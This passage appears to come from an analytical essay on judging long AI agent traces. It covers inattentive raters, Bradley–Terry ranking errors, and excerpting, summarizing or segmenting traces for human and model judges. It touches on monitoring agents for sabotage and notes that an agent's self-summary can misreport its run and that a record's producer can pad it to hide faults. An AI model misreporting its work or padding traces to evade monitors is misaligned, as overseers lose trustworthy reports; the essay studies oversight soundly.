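where R is the value an evaluator would assign after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β is never negative and measures how much of the true difference gets through to the vote. The default η is a leaning that has nothing to do with that difference, such as a habit of picking the first output or the better formatted one. The equation has the same form as the logit rule for a rationally inattentive evaluator, with β in place of 1/λ. Xing uses that rule to motivate the equation but does not derive it from the theory in general.

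### Close pairs and hidden differences

The following illustration uses invented numbers and no default.

| Pair | True difference | β | Log odds | Votes for the better output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Close | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Hidden | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

The last two pairs are hard for different reasons. In the close pair, the outputs are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which one wins. In the hidden pair, one output is much worse, but its fault takes effort to find, as when a fluent report relies on a test the agent never ran. Anyone who fits the Bradley–Terry model will conclude that both pairs are nearly tied.

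More votes of the same kind do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the product of β and the true difference. Xing also proves, more generally, that for any values assigned to the outputs, some set of defaults would reproduce the votes exactly. Even without defaults, any values that put the majority's choice ahead in every pair will fit the votes, given suitable β's. A larger reward model trained on the same votes has the same problem.

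Evaluators' defaults can distort scores without worsening the model's fit. If β is the same for every pair and evaluators give each output a bonus bᵢ for its length, the model fits perfectly with scores βRᵢ + bᵢ, which partly measure length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that winning responses were systematically longer and that Bradley–Terry preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality. Evaluators may have favored length, missed clinical errors that were hard to see, or both.

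### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Low attention would not affect the ranking if it were equally low for every pair, because without defaults a constant β multiplies every score by the same number. But differences in β between pairs can distort the ranking, which Xing shows with three outputs, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. In the table, ε is a small positive number.

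| Pair | True difference | β | Log odds in the votes | Log odds after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

The better output wins the majority in all three pairs. To find the fitted scores, set C's score to 0 and call the other two a and b. When log odds are small, the probability of winning is close to ½ + ℓ/4, so if each pair gets equally many votes, fitting them comes down to least squares. One chooses a and b to minimize

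(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε,

so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. B ranks first, although A is better and beats B in the votes.

A Bradley–Terry fit can rank two outputs in the wrong order because it requires A's lead over C to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Suppose that in the votes A leads B by ε and B leads C by 5ε, but A leads C by only ε instead of 6ε. The fit spreads the 5ε discrepancy evenly over the three pairs, which reduces A's lead over B by 5ε/3 and puts B ahead by 2ε/3. Collecting more votes would make this wrong ranking more certain, not correct it.

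The reversal still happens at ε = 0.4, where A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes and B beats C with 88%. When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the outputs by overall win rate, which puts B (64%) ahead of A (60%). B ranks above A because its superiority over C is easy to see.

Some pairs of agent runs may be harder for a reader to compare than others. Suppose B and C follow the same plan until C makes a mistake, while A solves the task in a different way. The reader can line up B and C and spot the mistake, but has to weigh A against C as a whole. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) reports experiments in which people chose between products with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. When a choice required the most difficult tradeoffs, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict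 themselves on a repeat of the same question than when it required the easiest. Closeness in value could not fully explain the difference.

### The number of votes needed

Xing also calculates how many votes it takes to learn which of two outputs is better. Suppose that the true difference is either δ or −δ, that there is no default, and that β is known. To keep the chance of naming the wrong output at or below α, one needs at least

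n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

votes. With α at 5%, the minimum is 324 votes when βδ is 0.1 and 1,296 when it is 0.05. Half the attention therefore requires four times the votes. If β is zero, no number of votes is enough.

The formula gives a minimum, and simple methods need more votes. Taking the majority would require about 1,100 votes in the first case and 4,300 in the second, still a ratio of four to one. More careful reading can therefore reduce the total time. If evaluators could double β by spending three times as long on each pair, they would need a quarter of the votes and three quarters of the time.

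### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Xing tested the theory on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data set has 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the total) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The test measures the part of the voting pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. Xing calls this part cyclic because it appears when the log odds around a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, don't sum to zero. The test expresses it as a share of the total squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes. The cyclic share is 31% in the three-output example and was 4.2% in the Arena votes.

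Some cyclic share appears by chance in any finite set of votes. Xing therefore simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, and their average cyclic share was 2.5%. Only 0.8% of the simulations had a cyclic share as high as the observed one (p = 0.008), so a single score per model probably does not fully describe these votes.

This evidence falls short of showing that uneven attention distorted the leaderboard. The votes combine many prompts and many voters, which can create a cyclic part even if everybody pays full attention. The analysis also covers only the pairs that the site showed often. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and it was no longer significant once the data also included pairs with few votes.

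The misfit is also small. Using one score per model loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and Xing estimates that only 0.0013 bits of this is real rather than noise. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) points out that a cyclic part does not mean that the majorities form a cycle. They do not form one in the example with A, B and C.

### Response times

If votes cannot show whether two outputs are close in quality or differ in a hidden way, the time evaluators take might. Xing looked at an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known on every trial.

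A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

The experiment also measured β directly, as the slope of the log odds against the true difference. It ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. By the formula for the number of votes, the first participant would need to make about 36 times as many choices as the second to provide the same evidence on a hard pair. Xing notes that β in this task depends on eyesight and effort as well as attention. Participants also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, with each extra second adding 0.91 to the log odds, but they may have looked longer at a bar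 because they were already leaning towards it.

Judging angles takes a second or two and involves no reading, so the result may not carry over to text. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that adding response times to votes can recover true differences that votes alone cannot, but a more basic difficulty is that the proof assumes evidence builds up at a speed equal to the true difference. If hiding a difference slows that build-up, the pair will look close in both its votes and its response times. Shubatt and Yang found that people took longer over comparisons with harder tradeoffs, so a slow answer need not mean that the options are close. A fast, evenly split vote is probably more informative, since it suggests that the evaluators hardly looked.

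Response times did not help in the one large test on text. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers with four human votes each. They treated faster votes as stronger preferences. The resulting models scored 47.2% on a standard benchmark, compared with 52.6% for plain Bradley–Terry and 47.7% when the strengths were random. The response times included the time annotators spent rating and justifying their choices, which may have obscured the signal. Using agreement among the four annotators to measure strength instead raised the score to 55.6%.

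### Does length lower β?

Xing's paper does not measure trace length, so the claim that longer traces lower β is an added assumption. It seems plausible because a longer trace has more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

The most relevant evidence is weak. In MultiPref, annotators spent longer on longer texts (a correlation of 0.47) and agreed very slightly less about them (a correlation of −0.07). The texts were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the lower agreement could also mean that the longer answers were closer in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts comparing long research answers agreed less when the systems were similarly good.

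*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people read while choosing between two answers. The text stayed blurred except where the reader pointed the mouse. Readers increasingly skipped words towards the end of an answer, especially in the one they rejected. If they do the same with reasoning traces, a late fault will affect their choice less than an early one. However, annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed. The items were also short, averaging 356 words including the prompt.

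A proper test needs pairs in which one output is better by a known amount, at several lengths. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a partial template. A language model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers compared them. The lawyers preferred the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But the better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues repeated 300 comparisons after rewriting the weaker document to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. This may not all be bias, since a more thorough legal analysis tends to be longer. The experiment is relevant to the default η because it varied which document was longer, but a test of β has to vary the length of both.

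One could do that by adding the same irrelevant material to both outputs and showing each pair in both orders. The padding leaves the true difference unchanged and gives neither output a length advantage, and averaging the log odds over the two orders cancels any habit of picking the first output. If the average still falls as the padding grows, β has fallen. The data would also need to separate each annotator's votes, because β varies so much between people, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that such data sets are scarce.

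As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose padding halves β, so the better output's share of the votes drops from 73% to 62%. Detecting this drop with 80% probability would take roughly 300 independent votes at each length. If each padded trace has 50,000 tokens, people reading both traces in each pair in full at 238 words a minute would need nearly 1,600 hours for those 300 votes. At $8 per million input tokens, a model judge could process the same pairs for $240, though its β might not respond to length the way a person's does.

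## The case for judging from excerpts or summaries

Excerpting gives the evaluator selected passages of a trace word for word, while summarizing gives a newly written, shorter account. Both discard text, and by Blackwell's theorem that can never help an ideal reader. The case for excerpts and summaries therefore depends on how real readers allocate their attention.

### When a helpful sender should withhold something

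In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model a sender who passes information to a reader for whom reading takes effort. The sender wants the reader to decide well but does not share that effort, much like a developer who wants correct verdicts from a hired annotator. Full disclosure is always best when the truth can take only two values, but when it can take more, the sender can sometimes get better decisions by withholding some information.

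A reader judging a single issue can only use information to tell which of two cases holds, so their attention cannot go to the wrong thing. When there are several issues, the reader must also choose what to learn about, and the easiest thing to learn may not be the most useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trace raises two issues, whether the agent's code works and whether the agent stayed within its permissions. A correct verdict is worth 30 points on the code and 40 on the permissions. Checking the code takes an hour and checking the permissions takes two. The annotator gets tired, so the first hour of work subtracts 5 points, the second 15 and the third 30.

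| What the annotator checks | Value to the developer | Cost of effort | Value minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Permissions | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 70 | 50 | 20 |

An annotator who has the whole trace checks only the code. If the developer removes the material about the code, the annotator checks the permissions instead, and the developer gets 40 rather than 30. The developer would do even better by giving each issue to a different annotator, which is one argument for having annotators read excerpts.

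Courts face a similar choice. In *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012) explain why a judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury. In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles an hour, and every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A wrong verdict counts as a loss of 100. Studying the first piece of evidence counts as a loss of 5 and shows whether the speed was below 20. Studying the second counts as a loss of 35 and shows whether the speed was between 10 and 50. The juror studies only the first piece and is wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes it, the juror studies the second and is wrong 10% of the time.

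This result depends on the juror choosing in advance what to study. Suppose they could look at the easy evidence first and then decide whether to continue. If it showed that the speed was not below 20, they would still have a 37.5% chance of being wrong, so it would be worth spending 35 in effort to remove all doubt. They would then never make a mistake, and excluding the easy evidence would do harm. People reading traces can usually decide as they go, which weakens the case for withholding easy material from them. Withholding still helps in the annotator example, because after an hour on the code, checking the permissions would take 45 in effort for a benefit of only 40.

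How much to withhold depends on the cost of attention. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) works this out for a teacher preparing a student for an exam that asks whether each statement is true, false or uncertain. The student loses points in proportion to the square of their error. If the three answers are equally likely, the paper's formulas imply that the teacher should reveal everything while the cost of attention is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.86, the teacher should sometimes present a true or false statement as uncertain. Between 0.86 and 2, the teacher should present every uncertain statement as either true or false. Above 2, the student learns nothing whatever the teacher does.

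The student in this model knows the teacher's policy and is not deceived by it. Even so, few people would want a summarizer to shade its findings on purpose, and the operator would have to know how much effort attention takes the reader to choose the right amount of shading. A related model, in UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, seems easier to apply. The sender gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear and full information when it is not, so the reader attends more closely to the unclear cases. A tool that screens traces could give a one-line verdict on obvious cases and the full evidence on doubtful ones, as long as it can tell them apart.

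In all of these models, the reader decides how hard to read. Model judges do not skip pages to save effort, so shortening must instead help them by removing text that they cannot ignore. Tu and colleagues found that a few irrelevant sentences made GPT-4o reject many more correct answers. The 2026 paper *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that model monitors often did better with less information.

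### What a summary cannot add

A summary cannot contain more information about the right verdict than the trace it came from. This is the data-processing inequality. If X is the truth about the trace, Y the trace and Z the summary, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof takes two lines. One can count the information that the trace and the summary provide together in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

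If the summarizer used only the trace, someone who already has the trace learns nothing more about X from the summary, so I(X; Z | Y) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

The inequality limits how much information the text contains, but real evaluators often extract far less than that limit. Suppose that one trace in ten is faulty and that each trace fully determines the verdict. A trace then contains 0.325 nats of information about the verdict. A judge that catches 55% of faulty traces and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones obtains only 0.053 nats, about a sixth of the total. A summary could lose half the information in the trace and still allow a much better verdict if the judge used more of what remained.

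Someone or something still has to read the whole trace to decide what to keep, so any gain from shortening it has to come from a cheaper reader or better use of attention. If a person gives the verdict, the saving is large, because a 5,000-token excerpt takes about 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute, compared with 2.6 hours for a 50,000-token trace. If a model gives the verdict, the operator saves money only by using a cheaper model for the first pass. When a model priced at $2 per million input tokens chooses the excerpt and an $8 model judges it, the input costs 14 cents, compared with 40 cents for sending the whole trace to the $8 model.

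### Ways of shortening a trace

The simplest method is to extract and then judge. A model or a program copies out the passages that seem relevant, and a judge sees only those. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a version called LiteTrajEval that uses fixed rules to shorten each run and then makes a single call to a judge. It works as follows:

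1. A language model studies earlier runs once and writes rules for recognizing suspicious tool outputs. The rules mark each step of a new run as an error, a warning or "ok".
2. A program rewrites bulky outputs in a more compact format and replaces repeated text with a short reference to its first appearance.
3. If the run is still longer than 50,000 characters, the program trims the longest outputs, starting with the steps marked "ok". Each step keeps a minimum length, which is highest for errors.
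4. Within a trimmed output, the program keeps passages that resemble the task and the step's input, and avoids passages that resemble ones it has already kept.
5. The judge receives the shortened run with the suspicious regions marked, and reports where and why the agent failed.

Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, which makes several model calls per run, on 73 failed runs, using GPT-5-mini for both. LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 in total and AgentRx $2.46. The table shows how often each system reported any failure and, for the runs where it did, what share of the failures marked by annotators it located to within three steps.

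| Runs | Reported a failure (AgentRx → LiteTrajEval) | Located the marked failures (AgentRx → LiteTrajEval) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 runs by a team of agents | 98% → 98% | 45% → 83% |
| 29 retail customer-service runs | 86% → 90% | 59% → 82% |

The improvement in locating failures looks large, but the score does not penalize a system for naming too many steps. In the one case that Phan and colleagues print in full, LiteTrajEval named three steps and AgentRx named one. The retail runs also averaged 36,000 characters, so most probably fitted within the limit without trimming. Phan and colleagues did not test the same judge on untrimmed runs or on successful ones. Their results therefore show that one cheap call can compete with an expensive procedure, but not that trimming made the judge more accurate. When the company used the system on its own agents, most of the reduction in length came from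 a few very large outputs, such as log search results.

Layered summaries are built from the bottom up. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026), a model describes the consequence of each step and includes a short piece of evidence. The evaluator then receives these descriptions, the task and the final screen. It lists every condition in the task and checks each one against the evidence. The descriptions are much shorter than the raw record but keep the order of events, so the evaluator can still trace how one event led to another.

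A judge can also choose its own excerpts. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gave judges recordings of people doing computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. In the faulty cases, the person recorded was following a slightly different instruction from the one the judge received. Some judges got the whole record in one request, with up to 300 screenshots. Others got tools for searching it and opening the screenshots they chose. The table gives results on the 528 harder cases, first for the whole record and then for selective reading. The false-alarm rates and informedness are calculated from the published accuracies.

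| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% → 90% | 44% → 28% | 0.37 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% → 90% | 30% → 34% | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47% → 71% | 14% → 33% | 0.33 → 0.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 61% → 65% | 6% → 25% | 0.55 → 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% → 32% | 37% → 38% | 0.20 → −0.06 |

GPT-5.5 improved on both measures, while Qwen raised four times as many false alarms as before. One plausible reason is that a judge has to search for the right evidence, and a weaker model that fails to find a screenshot may conclude that the step never happened. The comparison is confounded, though, because the judges used different sets of tools, and when Qwen and Gemini received the whole record, Lù and colleagues merged the screenshots in groups of four, which they did not do for the other three judges. Some of GPT-5.5's gain could come from avoiding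 a badly presented record.

A running record of facts drops the narrative and keeps only the current state of affairs. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this on 100-turn conversations in which users reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question in each turn. Each model answered either from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, or from the latest message and a summary of the current stock, budget or schedule, which a program had calculated exactly.

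With the full history, the accuracy of all three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. With the summary, accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the history and 82% to 86% with the summary. A careful reader could have worked out everything in the summary from the history, so the result fits the data-processing inequality. The summary helped because the program had already done the bookkeeping that the models did badly.

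These models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) were small or old, and they were answering questions rather than judging traces. The summary was always correct, and Şenol expects summaries written by a model to do less well. The summary also changed several things at once by shortening the text, removing the models' earlier mistakes and supplying the right totals.

Şenol's other experiment is closer to excerpting, since it kept the users' messages word for word. Three models attempted 48 math problems whose details arrived over four to nine turns, with or without the models' own earlier replies in view. Hiding those replies raised the share of problems GPT-4o-mini solved from 69% to 90%, and Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. Llama-4 Scout went from 85% to 96%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models improved because they no longer saw replies that had misled them.

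### Three levels of detail and a rule about quotations

TrajDebug, the system that Qi and colleagues built to find the critical error in a failed run, combines summaries with exact quotation. A model first writes three versions of every step, with limits of 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. All three must preserve constraints, plans, numbers, names and error messages.

The system then checks each step for mistakes. The model sees that step in full detail, recent steps in less detail and distant steps in the least. To report an error, the model must quote exactly both the agent's wrong statement or action and whatever it conflicts with, such as the user's instruction or an earlier tool output. The system drops any report that lacks either quote.

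Next, the system groups allegations about the same conflict and checks whether the agent later repaired the mistake. It keeps errors that still affected the run at the end, as well as repaired errors that had used up more than half of the run. Finally, a model compares the remaining candidates and picks the one that best explains the failure.

In one example, a customer with a $200 budget wanted to change a flight booking. The airline required all flights in a booking to have the same cabin class, but at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight. Several payments then failed, and by step 49 the agent had handed the customer over to a human. TrajDebug found 15 conflicts, grouped them into nine errors, kept four of these and chose step 25, the same step the annotators had chosen. An evaluator who read only the end of the record would have seen a payment problem.

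On the 86 long coding runs, TrajDebug found the right step in 21 (24.4%), while the best model that Qi and colleagues prompted directly found it in 15 (17.4%). This difference could easily be chance. On the 400 customer-service runs, TrajDebug beat the best directly prompted model by a single run. The average over seven sets of runs is more convincing, because TrajDebug scored 34.1% using a model that scored 25.7% when prompted directly.

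To get this improvement, TrajDebug used 1.38 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as direct prompting. Direct prompting with a vote over 40 answers used about as many tokens and closed almost half of the gap.

The directly prompted models had also seen only truncated runs, so the comparison is between a careful way of shortening a run and a crude one. In another test, TrajDebug worked from crudely cut text instead of its three levels of detail, and its accuracy fell from 24.4% to 15.1% on coding runs and from 52.8% to 20.0% on customer service. Removing the step that demanded quotations lowered accuracy less, to 20.9% and 46.3%. The way a trace is shortened evidently affects accuracy a great deal, but these results don't show that a good summary is better than the full text.

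### How much evidence has to survive

Shortening a trace helps only if the shortened version keeps the evidence that decides the verdict. Selection recall is the share of verdict-relevant passages that are kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge catches 55% of faults when it reads whole traces, 85% when it reads excerpts that contain the evidence, and none when the excerpts omit it. If each faulty trace has one decisive passage and selection recall is r, the judge's catch rate from excerpts is 0.85r. This exceeds 0.55 when r is above 0.55/0.85, or about 65%.

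That bar is fairly low when one passage is enough to reveal a fault, but many faults show up only when the reader combines several passages. If the judge needs all n passages and each independently has a 0.9 probability of being kept, the catch rate is 0.85 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Passages needed | Chance that all survive | Catch rate from excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 77% |
| 2 | 81% | 69% |
| 3 | 73% | 62% |
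| 4 | 66% | 56% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% |
| 8 | 43% | 37% |

When finding a fault requires four passages, excerpting roughly matches the 55% from reading the whole trace, and with five it does worse. To match that figure when a fault requires ten passages, the selector would have to keep each one with a probability of almost 96%.

Assuming independence may be too pessimistic. A selector that finds a forbidden deletion may then look for the instruction that forbade it, in which case the two passages tend to survive together. Evidence can also be repeated. If either of two passages is enough and each independently survives half the time, at least one survives 75% of the time, which is above the break-even point. In the airline example, the agent acted on the same wrong plan at steps 25, 27 and 31, so a selector had three chances to find it.

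False alarms change the calculation. Let c be the excerpt judge's catch rate when the evidence is present and f its false-alarm rate. If a faulty trace looks sound when its evidence is missing, the judge flags it at rate f, and its informedness is

rc + (1 − r)f − f = r(c − f).

If both judges have a false-alarm rate of 10%, the whole-trace judge has an informedness of 0.45 and the excerpt judge 0.75r, so excerpting is better when r is above 60%. If missing context raises the excerpt judge's false-alarm rate to 20%, r must be above 69%. An operator could estimate all of these rates from a sample of traces with known faults, by checking whether the excerpts kept the decisive passages and judging each trace both ways.

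Few studies report selection recall, and the available figures are not reassuring. TrajDebug's final list of candidates included the true critical error in only 42% of runs, compared with 14% for a random list of the same length. In the runs where the list included the error, the system identified it 46% of the time, compared with 30% for direct prompting. In Phan and colleagues' study, the rules alone marked a suspicious step in 57% of the failed runs by teams of agents and 31% of the failed retail runs. A judge that saw only the marked steps would have had nothing to examine in the rest. Both systems avoid this by also showing the judge a shortened version of the other steps, which seems sensible whenever the selector is unreliable.

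### What goes missing

In many of the faults that rules and keywords miss, every step looks normal. In one of the retail runs, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The agent called the cancellation tool, which worked as designed and cancelled the whole order without an error message. To see the fault, a judge needs the customer's request, the fact that the tool cancels whole orders, and the call itself. A selector that picks out signs of trouble could easily discard all three.

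When something did not happen, such as the agent asking for confirmation, there is no passage to copy. The selector has to report what it searched for and did not find, and the judge has to trust that search.

Summaries also add errors. In another invented example, a model summarizes each of a run's 120 steps separately and gets something important wrong in 1% of the summaries. About 70% of runs will then have at least one wrong summary. Many of these mistakes will not affect the verdict, but a judge who sees only the summaries cannot tell which ones do. A model that summarizes the whole trace at once has to read the same long input that a judge would, and may miss the same things.

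Requiring exact quotations helps catch invented claims, since a simple program can check whether a quoted passage appears in the trace. It doesn't help with passages that the selector left out, and an accurate quotation can still mislead without its context. When a quotation seems odd, a judge with access to the original can look up the surrounding steps, which is less work than reading the whole trace.

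The worst source for a summary is the system under evaluation. An agent's final reply is in effect its own summary of the run, and it may be wrong even if the agent is not trying to hide anything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) put single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It must have flagged the matching sound runs at the same rates, because the text it saw was identical, so its informedness was zero. When Mohammadi gave the same model the steps and told it to check each one, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 sound runs.

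Requiring the whole trace does not fully remove the conflict of interest, because whoever produces a record can also make it longer. *Attention Manipulation* (2017), an economic study of firms and customers, shows that a firm with something to hide may respond to disclosure rules by surrounding the unwelcome facts with irrelevant ones. Requiring simple descriptions doesn't solve the problem either, since firms may then make their products more complicated. For agent runs, it is safer to have a separate model or program choose the excerpts, using the tool calls and outputs that the surrounding software recorded as well as the agent's own account.

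## The case for reading everything in pieces or several times

Excerpts and summaries require less attention because they leave text out, so a verdict based on them depends on what the selector kept. An evaluator can instead keep the whole trace and give it more attention, dividing the work so that no single reading has to take in everything. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, since no information is lost, and accounts for the evidence that model judges do worse on long inputs. The approach suits models better than people, since another pass over a long trace takes a person hours but costs only cents with a model.

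### Ways to divide the reading

The simplest method is to cut the trace into segments, judge each one and combine the results. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the root cause of failures in long agent runs, describes a version in which a separate model call summarizes each segment, another arranges the summaries into an outline, and a last one identifies the step responsible. A run with m segments takes m + 2 calls. The system accepts only steps that exist in the run, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

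If a trace is cut between a tool call and its output, no judge sees the action and its result together. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a system that cuts only at safe points, such as after a tool's output or when the user gives a new instruction. The system also carries a running memory from one segment to the next.

A judge can also give a new verdict after every step of a run, which lets an operator stop a failing agent early. Other methods have several judges read the same trace and reconcile their findings, or give one judge tools to search the trace and open any part of it. A judge with search tools doesn't read every word, but unlike a judge given only selected excerpts, it can still open the passages it hasn't seen.

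### What rereading costs

Suppose a trace has n steps of s tokens each. A single pass reads ns tokens. A judge that rereads everything so far after each step reads s tokens, then 2s, then 3s, for a total of

s(1 + 2 + … + n) = s·n(n + 1)/2.

The total therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. For 100 steps of 500 tokens, a single pass at $8 per million tokens costs 40 cents, while rereading at every step takes 2.5 million tokens and costs about $20. If the run doubles to 200 steps, the single pass costs 80 cents and the rereading costs about $80. Rereading only after every tenth step would cut the cost of the 100-step run from about $20 to $2.20, although the cost would still grow with the square of the length.

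Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured the costs on failed runs by a team of agents. The judge, GPT-4o, had to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure. It read the log in one of four ways:

- It read the whole log at once.
- It read step by step and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake.
- It decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then divided that half again, until one step was left.
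- It read the whole log to name the agent, then went step by step through that agent's actions.

| Method | Tokens per log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 57% | 4.4% |
| Repeated halving | 34,659 | 44% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36% | 7.9% |
| Whole log, then step by step | 149,177 | 57% | 12.3% |

With halving, the judge reads about twice as much text as in one pass, because for a trace of length N, N + N/2 + N/4 and so on adds up to nearly 2N. When reading step by step, the judge read only five times as much text as in one pass, since it usually stopped well before the end.

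GPT-4o is an old model and all its scores for finding the right step are poor, so the figures mainly show the relative strengths of each kind of reading. Reading the whole log at once was better for naming the agent at fault, which requires comparing what several agents did. Reading step by step was slightly better for finding the exact step, but when Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, whole reading scored 43% and stepwise reading 34%. Stepwise accuracy also fell especially sharply on longer logs. This is partly to be expected, because a stepwise judge stops at the first step it suspects. If it wrongly suspects 2% of sound steps, it has only a 37% chance of reaching a mistake at step 50.

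### False alarms add up

Every segment that a judge checks is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose an operator cuts a 500,000-token transcript that has no problems into 20 segments, and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 2% per segment. If its errors are independent, the probability that it passes all 20 segments is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so it wrongly flags about 33% of such transcripts. But if the same few transcripts confuse the judge in every segment, the overall rate could be as low as 2%.

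A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but also miss more faults. Let c be the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate for one segment, and suppose a fault is visible in only one of m segments. If the operator flags a transcript whenever the judge flags any part of it, then

informedness = [1 − (1 − c)(1 − f)ᵐ⁻¹] − [1 − (1 − f)ᵐ] = (c − f)(1 − f)ᵐ⁻¹.

This is the judge's informedness on a single segment multiplied by the chance that the other segments raise no false alarm. The table shows the effect for 20 segments. Its numbers are invented and assume the standard bell-curve model, with a judge that catches 80% of faults at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

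| False alarms per segment | Catch rate per segment | False alarms per transcript | Catch rate per transcript | Informedness per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 33% | 86% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 72% | 18% | 76% | 0.58 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 10% | 66% | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 42% | 2% | 43% | 0.41 |

A moderately stricter threshold helps a little, but a very strict one makes things worse. None of the stricter thresholds brings the judge back to the 0.78 it achieves on a single segment.

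Judging a run as it grows creates the same problem. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) set the threshold for the run as a whole. Using past runs with known outcomes and a model that scores each run after every step, they estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. They record the highest value this ratio reaches in each successful run, and choose a threshold that only a small share of those peaks exceed. The limit on false alarms then holds however many times the judge checks the run.

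On HotpotQA questions, with the limit set at 40%, flagging a run whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 40% caught 84% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 60%. Setting a threshold on the peaks of the raw scores caught 36%, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. Informedness was 0.24 in both cases, so the safer threshold reduced false alarms only by missing more failures. The full method did better because it combined the evidence from successive scores. It caught 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%, for an informedness of 0.47.

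Few evaluators would accept a limit as loose as 40%. A 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, according to Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, and with fewer the method never flags anything. The guarantee also covers only runs similar to the calibration runs.

Another remedy is to have a second judge reread whatever the first one flagged. Suppose that, in the first row of the illustration, the second judge upholds 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. The catch rate per transcript is then 77%, the false-alarm rate 4% and informedness 0.73, which is higher than any threshold in the table achieves. This adds little reading, because a sound transcript averages 0.4 flagged segments, or 10,000 tokens. But the calculation assumes that the second judge doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both are the same model.

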